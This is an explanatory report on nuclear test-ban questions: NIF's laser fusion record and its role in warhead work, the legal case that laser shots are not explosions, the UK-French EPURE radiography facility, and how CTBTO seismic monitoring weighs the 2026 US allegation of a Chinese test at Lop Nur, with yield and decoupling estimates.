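Fusion joins two light nuclei into a heavier one. NIF uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse into helium and release a neutron carrying four-fifths of the energy. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot. In NIF's method it also has to be extremely dense, because it stays together for less than a ten-billionth of a second.

The fuel is frozen inside a capsule about two millimetres across, which sits inside a small gold cylinder. According to GAO, 192 laser beams strike the cylinder and create a bath of X-rays. The X-rays vaporise the capsule's surface, which flies outward and drives the rest inward, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. *The Question of Pure Fusion Explosions Under the CTBT* (Jones and von Hippel, 1998) states that fusion requires an inward speed of more than 300 kilometres a second and a capsule that shrinks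 to about a thirtieth of its original radius. This reduces the capsule's volume by a factor of about 27,000.

Fusion starts at the centre of the fuel. The helium nuclei it produces heat the surrounding fuel, which fuses in turn, and the burn spreads until everything flies apart. Physicists at NIF define ignition as the point at which the fusion energy exceeds the laser energy that reached the target, and they call the ratio of fusion energy to laser energy the gain.

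In a thermonuclear weapon, radiation from the primary compresses the secondary in a way broadly similar to how NIF compresses its fuel. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says NIF reaches 100 million degrees and 100 billion times atmospheric pressure, conditions it compares to those in stars and detonating nuclear weapons. Weapon physicists use NIF shots to check their computer models of matter under these conditions, in which a weapon releases most of its energy. Energy researchers want to use the fusion burn as a source of heat.

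### From ignition to 8.6 megajoules

NIF first achieved ignition on 5 December 2022. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the capsule released 3.15, according to heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*. Physics World's *National Ignition Facility demonstrates net fusion energy gain in world first* put the cost of the facility at $3.5 billion. Less of the coverage mentioned the shot's purpose, which according to Exchange Monitor was to test whether weapon components could withstand a burst of neutrons from an enemy weapon.

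The yield reached 5.2 megajoules in February 2024 and 8.6 megajoules on 7 April 2025, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). The laser delivered 2.08 megajoules in the April shot, so the gain was a little over 4. (NIF's director, Gordon Brunton, gives 2.05 megajoules.) The same improved design had produced only 5 megajoules in February 2025. The laboratory attributes the difference to a better-made target and better laser delivery, which shows how sensitive these implosions are to small flaws. The 8.6-megajoule yield was still the record in March 2026, according to *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026).

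By then, debris had damaged the laser's final optics, and the laboratory had lowered the maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, blamed delays in maintenance funding. He planned to return to 2.05 megajoules between July and September 2026 and to consider 2.2 the following year.

The next step is an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules of laser energy, which NNSA (2026) moved into its next phase in April. NIF's builders left room for seven amplifiers on each beamline but installed five, so engineers can add two more. The laboratory expects about a fifth more laser energy to produce yields above 30 megajoules, more than three times the record, because a stronger implosion lets more of the fuel heat itself. Brunton expects the upgraded laser to start operating in 2032 if it is funded. GAO reported a cost of $470 million to $1 billion and possible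 completion as late as fiscal year 2035. Two years earlier, NNSA had put its upgrade options at $200 million to $300 million.

NNSA's long-term goal is a yield above 200 megajoules, which would need a new facility. Brunton's plans place it in the 2040s.

### Who gets the laser

NIF belongs to NNSA's fusion programme, which sits in the office responsible for maintaining and modernising warheads. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* gives this division of shots for fiscal year 2016:

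| Purpose | Shots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matter at extreme temperatures and pressures | 165 | 40% |
| Progress towards ignition | 146 | 35% |
| Basic science | 38 | 9% |
| New experimental equipment | 35 | 8% |
| Other national security work | 33 | 8% |

The table has no row for energy. The laboratory said it wanted ignition as a tool for stockpile stewardship, although the ignition shots are also relevant to energy because a fusion power station would need ignition too. Basic science got slightly less than the 10 to 15 percent that a National Academies committee had expected after 2010. These figures are ten years old, and NIF has since averaged fewer shots, 337 a year between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, but the categories have changed little. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Time Allocation and Experiment Scheduling* lists fusion, stockpile science, basic science and other national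 security work as the four programmes that receive laser time.

The laboratory used to give energy more prominence. In 2008 the National Ignition Facility listed its purposes as to check models of the stockpile, inform decisions about "virtually inexhaustible fusion energy", and do basic science, in that order. After it failed to reach ignition by 2012, NNSA's next plan shifted the emphasis towards stewardship and fundamental science, according to *Report defines new path for NIF* (2012). The laboratory's latest annual report describes the facility's role as supporting "stockpile modernization" and serving outside scientists. Evangelista, writing for the laboratory, calls deterrence its core mission.

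The weapon work has also become more direct. On 1 October 2025 a team placed gram-sized samples of plutonium from two pits near a capsule that released 3.6 megajoules and more than a billion billion neutrons. One pit came from a W87-0 warhead and the other was newly made for the W87-1. The team wanted to learn how the plutonium would withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. Brunton lists a recent high-yield shot as support for certifying the W87-1. So NIF now helps to bring a modified warhead into service as well as to maintain old ones.

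Energy research still benefits from the facility, because what physicists learn there about igniting a capsule is useful to fusion companies. In the past year the laboratory has opened an institute to work with those companies. Heinrichs, of the Hudson Institute, argues that laser fusion is both a possible energy technology and a core part of stewardship, and that the United States lacks a national strategy for either use.

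### How far NIF is from a power station

Even at a gain of 4, NIF uses far more energy than it releases. The gain counts only the laser light that reaches the target, and GAO notes that producing that light takes about a hundred times as much energy. The record shot therefore used roughly 200 megajoules to release 8.6, or about 4 percent of the energy supplied. With this laser, fusion would need a gain of about 100 to match the energy supplied, and more than twice that to generate enough electricity to run the laser, because power stations lose over half their heat. Newer kinds of laser waste much less energy.

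A power station would also have to fire far more often than NIF, which fires about one shot a day. Producing a gigawatt of heat from 8.6-megajoule shots would take about 116 shots a second. Each shot destroys a precisely made target, and the electricity from the record shot would have sold for only about 12 cents, assuming half the heat became electricity and the price was ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

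None of this rules out laser fusion as a source of power. Larger yields would ease the problem, and a 200-megajoule shot would be worth studying for either purpose. But weapon scientists can learn a great deal from one expensive shot a day, even though that isn't commercially viable for producing power.

### Why a laser shot is not legally an explosion

The legal argument began before the test ban. At the 1975 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Switzerland asked how the treaty applied to laser fusion. The treaty forbids most countries from acquiring any nuclear explosive device, so a broad reading could have stopped their laser fusion research.

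The United States replied that the devices researchers were working on did not count. Its statement covered reactions that lasers or particle beams start in "millimeter-sized pellets", where the energy is released very quickly but is "non-destructively contained within a suitable vessel". It based this conclusion on what it then understood about research that was still at an early stage. Few governments objected, and Germany and Japan went on to do such research openly.

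In 1997 the Clinton administration applied the same reasoning to the CTBT. According to the analysis of Article I on the Federation of American Scientists site, the 1975 statement means that energy releases at NIF, then in the planning stage, are not nuclear explosions. This was a slightly bigger step than it looks, because the 1975 statement was about devices a country may not own, and the CTBT is about events it may not cause.

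Other governments seem to have accepted that step. When Germany signed the CTBT, it declared that nothing in the treaty should hinder research on controlled fusion or its economic use. The National Academy of Sciences lists laser fusion among the activities that negotiators understood the treaty would not prohibit.

The argument cannot rest on the amount of energy, because the State Department's letter submitting the treaty to the Senate describes the ban as covering every nuclear explosion, "however small". The following figures also show that size has little to do with what is allowed.

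| Release of nuclear energy | Megajoules | TNT equivalent | Legal in the American view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIF, December 2022 | 3.15 | 0.75 kg | Yes |
| Hydronuclear test at the old four-pound limit | 7.6 | 1.8 kg | No |
| NIF, April 2025 | 8.6 | 2.1 kg | Yes |
| NIF after the upgrade | Over 30 | Over 7 kg | Yes |
| Fission test at the limit Britain wanted in 1994 | 188 | 45 kg | No |
| Planned high-yield facility | Over 200 | Over 48 kg | Yes |

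Speed and containment don't separate the two kinds of experiment either. The record shot released its energy in less than a ten-billionth of a second, so it was also sudden. A strong steel vessel could contain a fission explosion equivalent to two kilograms of TNT, but the test would still be illegal under the American standard.

That leaves the process and the apparatus. The American criterion for fission is whether a neutron chain reaction grows, and laser fusion has no such reaction. Burning fusion fuel does heat its surroundings and so keeps itself going, but "supercritical" is a term from fission physics, and applying it here would be a stretch. The apparatus matters because a laser the size of a stadium can't be a bomb. A paper in the physicist Richard Garwin's archive at the Federation of American Scientists describes the treaty as meant to rule out any sudden release of nuclear energy,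 whether from fission or fusion, that could serve as a weapon or help someone develop one. NIF's fusion reactions clearly couldn't serve as a weapon. Whether they help someone develop one is harder to settle, since the laboratory uses the facility for weapon research every week, though it doesn't explode anything resembling a weapon there.

### The worry about pure fusion weapons

All known thermonuclear weapons need a fission explosion to set off the fusion. A pure fusion weapon would not need one, so it would not need plutonium or enriched uranium, the materials that inspectors track to stop countries from building bombs.

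Suzanne Jones and Frank von Hippel, physicists at Princeton, raised this problem in 1998. They objected to the words "and similar experiments", which followed laser fusion in the Clinton administration's list of permitted work. Weapon laboratories were trying to compress fusion fuel with magnetic fields or chemical explosives, and explosives are easy to carry. Jones and von Hippel didn't object to lasers, which nobody expected to shrink enough to fit on a missile.

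Jones and von Hippel's main example was a joint project of Los Alamos and its Russian counterpart at Sarov. Explosives would generate a huge electric current, whose magnetic field would crush a metal cylinder containing hot fusion fuel. They estimated that the device would weigh about three tons and that its fusion might release as much energy as 0.2 to 2 tons of TNT. An ordinary three-ton bomb would do as much blast damage. But neutrons from the fusion could kill people 200 to 500 metres away in the open, or 100 to 300 metres away among concrete buildings. The area affected would be comparable to that of a nerve gas warhead.

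With Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapon scientist, they proposed banning tritium from any fusion experiment driven by explosives until an open review had set permanent rules. Researchers could still take measurements with deuterium alone, which is very hard to ignite. They also put forward Garwin's suggestion to cap the energy released by fusion driven directly by explosives at the equivalent of a tenth of a gram of TNT. NIF's record shot released about 20,000 times as much, so the proposal separated permitted experiments from banned ones almost entirely by the apparatus used.

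*The Question of Pure-Fusion Explosions under the CTBT* (Jones, Kidder and von Hippel, 1998) reports that the weapon laboratories had already argued inside the government that if small fusion explosions driven by lasers were legal, so were those driven by simpler and cheaper machines. Their argument was consistent, but they ignored the reason for exempting lasers, which was that lasers can't become weapons. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos during the Second World War, doubted that the research would produce a pure fusion weapon, but he urged Clinton to declare that the United States would not pay for work towards one. The officials could not agree on a limit and left "nuclear explosion" undefined.

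Jones and colleagues themselves saw no immediate danger. Soviet scientists had tried since the early 1950s to ignite fusion with explosives alone but had reached only about a tenth of the temperature they needed. An American method that used electric pulses to make X-rays looked no easier to make portable, because explosive generators delivered their current more than ten times too slowly.

Others did extend the worry to lasers. According to Peace Magazine's *Pure Fusion Weapons?*, a pure fusion weapon would require proof that fusion can release more energy than the driver puts in, and then a driver small enough to deliver. NIF has met the first requirement, if only the energy in the laser light counts as input. It has not helped with the second, harder requirement, and the article concedes that nobody could shrink NIF's lasers into a weapon.

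The undefined words matter more now that private companies are building such machines. In August 2026, NNSA signed a cooperation agreement with Pacific Fusion as the company broke ground on a campus in Albuquerque (NNSA, 2026). Pacific Fusion plans to compress its fuel with electric pulses instead of lasers. The 1997 analysis separately lists pulsed-power experiments as lawful, but the 1975 statement mentions only lasers and particle beams. The omission is harmless in this case because a machine that fills a building is no more portable than NIF. A company that wanted to use explosives would need a clearer statement of what is allowed.

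### The French and Chinese lasers

France has a similar laser near Bordeaux, the Laser Mégajoule, run by the military branch of its atomic energy commission. The first experiments took place in 2014. The laser's design energy is roughly 1.3 megajoules, well below NIF's, and NIF remains the only facility to have achieved ignition. France built it as part of the programme that replaced nuclear testing after 1996, so there was never much doubt that the French laser was mainly for weapons research, although civilian scientists get some of the laser time.

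China appears to be building a larger laser facility at Mianyang, the city in Sichuan where its main warhead laboratory is based. Reuters reported in January 2025 that satellite images showed four wings for lasers around a central hall. Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, estimated that the hall was about 50 percent bigger than NIF's. Size is only a rough guide to what a laser can do, and it does not guarantee ignition.

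William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, told Reuters that any country with such a facility would probably use it to gain confidence in its warheads and improve their designs. Omar Hurricane, a senior fusion scientist at Livermore, was less concerned, pointing out that several other countries had fusion lasers and that it is hard to stop scientific progress.

Alberque's description fits NIF just as well. China has few past tests to draw on, so its designers might learn more from a good laser than the Americans learn from NIF, but they could not use it to test a new primary. The United States also has no legal ground to object to the laser at Mianyang, because the argument it has made since 1975 covers that laser as much as its own.

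## How do Britain and France share a warhead research facility?

Britain and France carry out some of their lawful weapons research in the same building, at the EPURE facility in Valduc, Burgundy. Each country sets off explosives around warhead materials there and X-rays the result. Prime Minister David Cameron and President Nicolas Sarkozy agreed to this in a treaty they signed in London on 2 November 2010. The joint programme, Teutates, also includes a centre for developing X-ray machines and cameras at Aldermaston, the home of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment.

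The main official reason for sharing a facility was to save money. *10 Years of Cooperation between France and the UK*, a 2020 brochure from the French atomic energy commission (CEA), whose military branch owns EPURE, reports that a joint study found the two countries needed similar equipment at about the same time, and that one facility would cost less than two. According to Arms Control Wonk's *UK-France Nuclear Weapons Coop* (2010), EPURE would replace an existing French facility and presumably make a planned British one, Core Punch, unnecessary.

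### What the X-rays show

The test object sits inside a sealed steel vessel with windows of lighter metal. Explosives crush it, and X-ray machines take pictures through the windows. The event lasts about 100 microseconds. CEA's *Epure* (2025) describes two kinds of experiment. Some use a full-size object with an inert metal in place of plutonium. Others use plutonium at a reduced scale, in amounts that CEA says are too small to release nuclear energy through fission.

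The plutonium experiments are what Americans call subcritical, and like those in Nevada they presumably release a trace of nuclear energy. They were also EPURE's main advance for France. Previously, French scientists could X-ray only substitute materials and had to estimate how plutonium's behavior would differ.

An X-ray image records how much radiation gets through the object:

transmitted ÷ incoming = e^(−κρl)

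Here ρ is the density of the material, l is the length of the X-rays' path through it, and κ measures how strongly it absorbs them. At EPURE the materials can weaken the X-rays by a factor of about 10,000. At that level, 1 percent more material in the path cuts the signal by about 9 percent, so small differences in density change the signal noticeably. The first machine's flash lasts 60 billionths of a second. A surface moving at three kilometres a second travels less than a fifth of a millimetre in that time, which keeps the picture sharp. Scientists use the image to locate the boundaries between materials and calculate densities, then compare both with their computer models.

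A single image shows only how much material lies along each line of sight, not where on the line it is. That is enough to work out the object's density at every point if it stays perfectly round, but if one side caves in early, a single view may miss the flaw or misplace it. EPURE therefore has three machines around the object, which can fire together to show its shape at one moment or one after another to follow the implosion.

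Each machine can fire only once per experiment, so designers have to choose between viewing the experiment from more angles and viewing it at more moments. CEA plans to give each machine several flashes, like the American Scorpius.

The extra machines also interfered with each other. In trials, the first machine's X-rays scattered around the hall and reached the second machine's detector at ten times the acceptable level. A steel tube between the machine and the vessel would have solved most of the problem, but the vessel might have hit it in an earthquake. Engineers instead lined the walls with tungsten tiles and steel plates and put smaller shields around the equipment.

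### Who owns it and who pays

The *Treaty between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2012) took effect on 1 September 2011. France's CEA owns EPURE and is legally responsible for its safety, while the British defence secretary owns the Aldermaston centre. Each country has "guaranteed and unhindered access" to the other's facility for 50 years.

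France paid for the first phase of EPURE and Britain paid for the Aldermaston centre. Since January 2015 the two have split joint costs equally, while each pays for work that serves only its own programme. The published treaty doesn't give either country a fixed share of running time, and it leaves operating details to separate, classified arrangements. The experiments all use one firing point, and preparing the first X-ray machine takes several weeks, so the two countries have to agree on a schedule well in advance.

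Sharing one facility is very likely cheaper than building two, but nobody outside the two governments can check how much they have saved, or how far the delays have reduced the savings. In *France* (Quin, 2021), a written answer to the British Parliament, a defence minister confirmed that the countries shared costs equitably but withheld the figures. His successor Luke Pollard also refused to release them in September 2025, saying this "would prejudice international relations".

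### Delays and the first experiments

The first machine, AIRIX, arrived on time because France already had it. CEA had used it for 13 years at Moronvilliers, an older French site, before moving it to Valduc in 2013. Most of the rest came about three years late.

| Part | Date in the treaty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First X-ray machine | 2014 | Ready in July 2014 |
| Aldermaston centre | 2014 | In use by 2015 |
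| British assembly buildings | 2016 | Ready in 2019 |
| Second machine to be installed | 2019 | In service in November 2022 |
| Third machine to be installed | 2022 | First X-rays in November 2024 |
| Second firing point | 2022 | Absent from CEA's 2025 account of the building work |

France carried out its first experiment at EPURE in October 2014 and had done more than ten by late 2020. The first British experiment came much later. According to the 2020 brochure, it could "now go ahead" because the buildings were ready and the materials had arrived under guard. CEA's later chronology of the site gives no date for it, and British ministers have treated such dates as confidential.

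Merlin, Britain's main contribution, was the last machine to arrive. Engineers tested it at Aldermaston from 2015 to early 2019, then took it apart and rebuilt it in Burgundy. By then France had installed a newer machine of its own, and in December 2023 the two French machines were used for EPURE's first experiment with two images. In October 2025 CEA was still bringing Merlin into service. It expected the first experiment with all three machines that December, but it is unclear whether the experiment took place then.

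CEA now runs two shifts, from eight in the morning until midnight, hoping to fire as often with three machines as it did with one. It is also designing a vessel for larger test objects with more explosive, for use from about 2030. The new vessel would leave no room in the hall for the outer safety enclosure, so engineers have to rethink how to contain the plutonium if the first barrier leaks.

Aldermaston's role has shrunk. Pollard told Parliament in September 2025 that the technology centre was "being repurposed to support other programmes", although work continued there on an explosives facility that the two countries had added to Teutates in 2014. According to *France* (Pollard, 2025), another written answer, no French staff are based at Aldermaston or at Burghfield, the other main British warhead site. The two countries now cooperate on experiments mostly in France.

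### What the Northwood Declaration added

Britain and France announced closer nuclear cooperation on 10 July 2025 in the UK Government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025). The declaration set up a Nuclear Steering Group, led by the French presidency and the British Cabinet Office, to coordinate "nuclear policy, capabilities and operations". The group first met in Paris in December 2025. The Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026) reported a meeting in London this November.

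The declaration does not mention EPURE or warhead research, though the word "capabilities" could cover both. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, thought the group was likely to extend the technical cooperation that began in 2010. *France* (Pollard, 2026), a minister's answer about a French submarine missile, mentions Teutates and Northwood together but describes only Teutates as research. The most visible result so far came in operations, when British fighters took part in a French nuclear exercise for the first time in October 2026.

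The group must also carry out a confidential Letter of Intent between the two leaders, according to the UK Government (2026). So Northwood has put Teutates under closer political direction, but outsiders can't tell whether it has also changed what happens at Valduc.

### Keeping secrets in a shared hall

Britain and France each have their own assembly hall and explosives store at EPURE. Only a country's own staff work in its area, and visitors need approval from that country's security authorities. Each country prepares its own experiments and records its own sensitive data. Mixed British and French teams operate the X-ray machines and handle maintenance, scheduling and radiation protection. Important loudspeaker announcements are made in both English and French.

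The machines themselves could give secrets away. Designers choose the exact moment of the X-ray flash to catch the stage of the implosion that interests them, so each country classifies the time between detonation and flash. Most of the timing equipment is shared and would normally reveal it. Engineers therefore inserted an extra delay between the firing signal and the signal that triggers the measuring instruments. Suppose the flash comes 40 microseconds after detonation and the hidden delay is 7. The shared equipment would then show 33, and only the country running the experiment could correct the figure. (These numbers are invented.)

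The treaty also allows the two countries to exchange classified information about weapon safety and about certifying warheads, but the recipient may use it only for the purpose for which the other country provided it. Britain must take back the waste from its experiments, so France does not keep the debris from British test objects.

### What the allies can and can't check

Each government can run its experiments "without scrutiny" from the other, as long as the experiments follow the safety rules and stay within the facility's limits. The British nuclear safety regulator vouches for British experiments. French and British regulators conduct joint safety inspections. The French site manager may inspect the British areas, but only with British agreement and accompanied by the senior British manager.

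Each country's staff can see when vessels arrive and how often the other country uses the machines, so each should learn a good deal about the scale and timing of the other's work. The safety rules presumably also limit how much explosive and plutonium an experiment can contain. But those rules exist to prevent accidents, and the treaty gives neither country a right to confirm that the other's experiment stayed subcritical. The joint radiation team might notice an unexpected burst of neutrons, though neither government presents this as a form of verification.

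Other countries learn even less, because the treaty has no provision for foreign observers or for sharing measurements with the CTBTO. They have to take the two governments' word that the amounts of plutonium are small.

EPURE shows that two nuclear powers can use the same machines for years while protecting their most sensitive results. But Britain and France were already allies, and the treaty's preamble treats a threat to one country's vital interests as a threat to the other's. The separate halls and false timings are meant to limit what a trusted partner learns. They were not designed for the problem rivals would have of showing each other that an experiment was legal.

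### Does it support the test ban or entrench the arsenals?

Critics objected to Teutates from the start. In *Teutates*, a blog post for the British pacifist magazine Peace News, Bazley complained that the treaty committed both countries to 50 years of work on nuclear weapons. She also argued that EPURE could simulate the conditions of underground tests, so the test ban was "neatly bypassed".

The second charge goes too far, because EPURE reproduces only the stage before the nuclear explosion, which Article I of the test ban does not prohibit. Her complaint about the 50 years is stronger. Once both governments had approved the second phase, a country wanting to leave normally had to give ten years' notice, and it would still owe its share of the cost of dismantling. If France withdrew from EPURE before September 2036, Britain could reclaim all the capital it had invested. However, a country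 can leave with a year's notice if a later treaty, which might include a future disarmament agreement, conflicts with this one.

The programme also goes beyond maintaining old warheads. CEA says the timetable for building EPURE followed the milestones for renewing French weapons, and that the facility helps designers "adapt" warheads as other countries' defences change. Aldermaston is leading Britain's development of a replacement warhead, Astraea, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise 2025 Annual Update to Parliament* (2025).

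The governments reply that experiments like these let them keep their weapons safe and reliable without nuclear tests. Both ratified the test ban in 1998, and the Teutates treaty reaffirms their commitments under it. Number 10's *UK–France Summit 2010 Declaration on Defence and Security Co-operation* (2010) promised that the work would comply fully with their international obligations.

This reply and much of the criticism can both be true. A government that trusts its warheads has less reason to test them, but it is also under less technical pressure to give them up. Britain and France would probably have made the same choice about keeping their arsenals without Teutates, since France already had an X-ray facility and Britain was planning one. Teutates seems to have made it cheaper for them to keep their weapons and more expensive to leave the joint programme.

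The governments' case is stronger because neither country now has a nuclear test site. France dismantled its Pacific site after its last explosions in 1996, and Britain can no longer use the one in Nevada. Without a site, they would find it much harder than the United States to resume nuclear explosions, so they depend more on facilities like EPURE.

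## What can outside monitoring detect?

Even British and French scientists who share a building have to trust each other that an experiment stayed subcritical. Other governments monitor from hundreds of kilometres away, with instruments that can reliably identify only much larger events. According to CTBTO (2026), its International Monitoring System (IMS) can identify events above about 500 tons of TNT as consistent with a nuclear explosion. That is about 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and half the one kiloton for which the network was intended, according to SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from a German research institute. Below 500 tons the network still records many events, but its data often aren't enough to establish what caused them.

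### Detecting, locating and identifying an explosion

The network's seismic stations matter most for detecting a test deep under a desert, because little except vibrations may reach the surface. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the CTBTO's data centre detects an event. Software compares the latest vibrations at each station with the average over a longer period, and counts a sudden jump as a signal. Many stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over an area. Combining their recordings strengthens a real wave relative to random noise by up to the square root of the number of instruments, so 16 seismometers can make a station up to four times as sensitive. The software then looks for a place and time that would explain signals at several stations, and analysts review what it finds.

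The reviewed catalogue for the region around Lop Nur, China's test site, contains more than 5,000 events from 2003 to 2025. Kitov estimates that it is complete only down to about magnitude 4. Each whole step in magnitude means ground motion ten times as large. Many weaker events are in the raw data, and analysts can find some of them by searching for waves that resemble those of an earlier event in nearly the same place. Two experts quoted in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) say this method might reveal explosions of a few tons or less at a known test site, where old explosions provide the pattern.

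Seismologists locate an event by comparing when its waves reach different stations. With too few stations, the estimated location can be badly wrong. After a tremor near Russia's Arctic test site in August 1997, data from one or two stations were consistent with an event at the site, but data from more stations placed it under the sea off the coast (Los Angeles Times' *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent*).

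Analysts identify explosions by comparing compression waves with shear waves. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which produces strong compression waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves. Mine blasts are explosions too, but miners usually fire many charges in quick succession, which makes the signal longer and more complicated. Analysts also compare new signals with old recordings. For example, researchers found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur in February 2022 looked more like those of past earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests (*The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022)).

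None of these comparisons can show that an explosion was nuclear, because a chemical explosion of similar size produces much the same waves. The best proof from a distance is radioactive gas or dust, but a well-sealed test may release neither.

### Why the smallest tests escape

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude using formulas fitted to past tests. A common one for hard, old rock, like that at the former Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, is

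m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. For 500 tons it gives a magnitude of about 4.2. For a hydronuclear test of two kilograms it gives about 0.2, which means ground motion roughly 10,000 times smaller. The formula is unreliable for explosions this small, and the real gap is probably wider, since two kilograms is 250,000 times less than 500 tons.

Both figures are for an explosive packed tightly against rock. A steel vessel would absorb much of the shock and keep radioactive gas from escaping. The chemical explosive could produce much of the remaining signal.

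### The accusation against China

For years the State Department expressed only concerns about Chinese activity at Lop Nur. Its April 2025 compliance report mentioned no new issues, according to the Hoover Institution. On 6 February 2026, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He also said that China was preparing for tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons" and had used decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Rusten (2026) quotes the speech at length in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*.

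Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw gave details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute in Washington. He said a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC, and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything but a single explosion. Six days later in Geneva, he made the slightly weaker claim that it was a "probable explosion", and said the signals came from a single firing and were not typical of mining (Newsday).

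China's ambassador in Geneva called the charge a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry called it "entirely groundless" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026). Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) report in *Nuclear Testing* that China did not comment on the seismic events themselves.

### What the stations recorded

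The CTBTO made two statements that seem to conflict. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said that the IMS had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the day of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this (JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026)). China's ambassador in Vienna cited this statement in his country's defence. On 17 February, Floyd said the IMS had detected two very small events that day at 09:18, 12 seconds apart.

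Both statements can be true, because the first was about identifying an explosion and the second about detecting a tremor. Floyd said that with this data alone it was "not possible to assess the cause" of the events with confidence. They were far below 500 tons, too small for the network to be expected to identify an explosion, so his first statement did not clear China.

The location is also uncertain. Floyd's approximate coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart. Rusten puts both more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the test site. If the coordinates were exact, the second event could not be the collapse of a cavity left by the first, but they could easily be wrong by tens of kilometres. With a single array, a three-degree error in the direction of the waves moves the estimated source by about 38 kilometres at this distance.

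NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found the 09:18 signal independently. The signal's compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them, and that it could not fix the location precisely. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, said the event could still have been natural (Brumfiel 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

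Kitov reprocessed three days of IMS data from a wider area around the site and found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Two-thirds of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggested to him that many were mine blasts or other industrial activity. He did not single out the events at 09:18, and his results still needed an analyst's review. They do show how common small tremors are in the region, and the time of the alleged test is as consistent with mining as with weapons work.

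Yeaw said the American judgement came from comparisons with historical explosions and earthquakes. One weakness of that comparison is that China's tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 were much larger. They had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), and even the smallest moved the ground about 140 times as much as a magnitude 2.75 event.

### From magnitude 2.75 to a yield

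If the event was an explosion in close contact with rock, its magnitude gives a rough yield. Rearranging the formula for hard rock gives

Y = 10^((2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75) ≈ 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tons

The answer depends heavily on the formula. The 0.75 comes from much larger tests, and for explosions below a kiloton seismologists may replace it with 1, so that magnitude falls by one unit for each tenfold drop in yield. The rock also matters. The ground beneath Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves, so it takes a bigger explosion there to produce the same magnitude.

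| Formula | Where it applies | Yield at magnitude 2.75 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y | Hard rock, fitted to larger tests | 5 tons |
| m = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y | Hard rock, adjusted for small explosions | 20 tons |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y | Nevada, fitted to larger tests | 36 tons |

The Nevada formula is probably the least suitable for Lop Nur, where China tested in granite, among other rocks. Published estimates mostly fall between the yields given by the other two formulas. Weitz, writing for the Hudson Institute, gives about five tons and the State Department ten, while the Hoover Institution derives about twenty from the National Research Council's 2012 study. An error of 0.2 in the magnitude would change these figures by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8.

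Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told Science that a few tons of chemical explosive could also have produced the signal (*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, 2026). He saw nothing in the signal that required a nuclear explosion, or any explosion.

### What a cavity would change

An explosion packed against rock crushes and cracks it, which sends out strong waves. In a large cavity the pressure spreads over the walls, and if it stays low enough the rock flexes and springs back. The decoupling factor is how many times larger the explosion can be while producing the same signal:

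actual yield = apparent yield × decoupling factor

The highest decoupling factor on record, about 70, comes from a test in a salt dome. Liang reports that the 2012 study gave an expected factor of only 20 to 40 for other rock. Experiments with chemical explosives in long, tunnel-like cavities achieved factors of about 5 to 10, according to Kitov.

| Apparent yield | Tunnel (5–10) | Cavity in hard rock (20–40) | Best case, in salt (70) |
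|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tons | 25–50 tons | 100–200 tons | 350 tons |
| 10 tons | 50–100 tons | 200–400 tons | 700 tons |
| 20 tons | 100–200 tons | 400–800 tons | 1,400 tons |

So the same weak signal could come from an ordinary chemical blast of a few tons or a muffled nuclear explosion of more than a kiloton. The middle column is most relevant to an elaborate attempt to hide a test at Lop Nur, because China's known underground tests there were not in salt.

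Muffling an explosion that well takes a lot of digging. Kitov gives a cavity radius of about 20 metres for one kiloton. If the volume grows in proportion to the yield, 400 tons needs a radius of nearly 15 metres, which means excavating about 13,000 cubic metres of rock, enough to fill five Olympic swimming pools. Radioactive gas might also leak through cracks, and the 2012 study warned that a government could not be sure beforehand how well the cavity would work.

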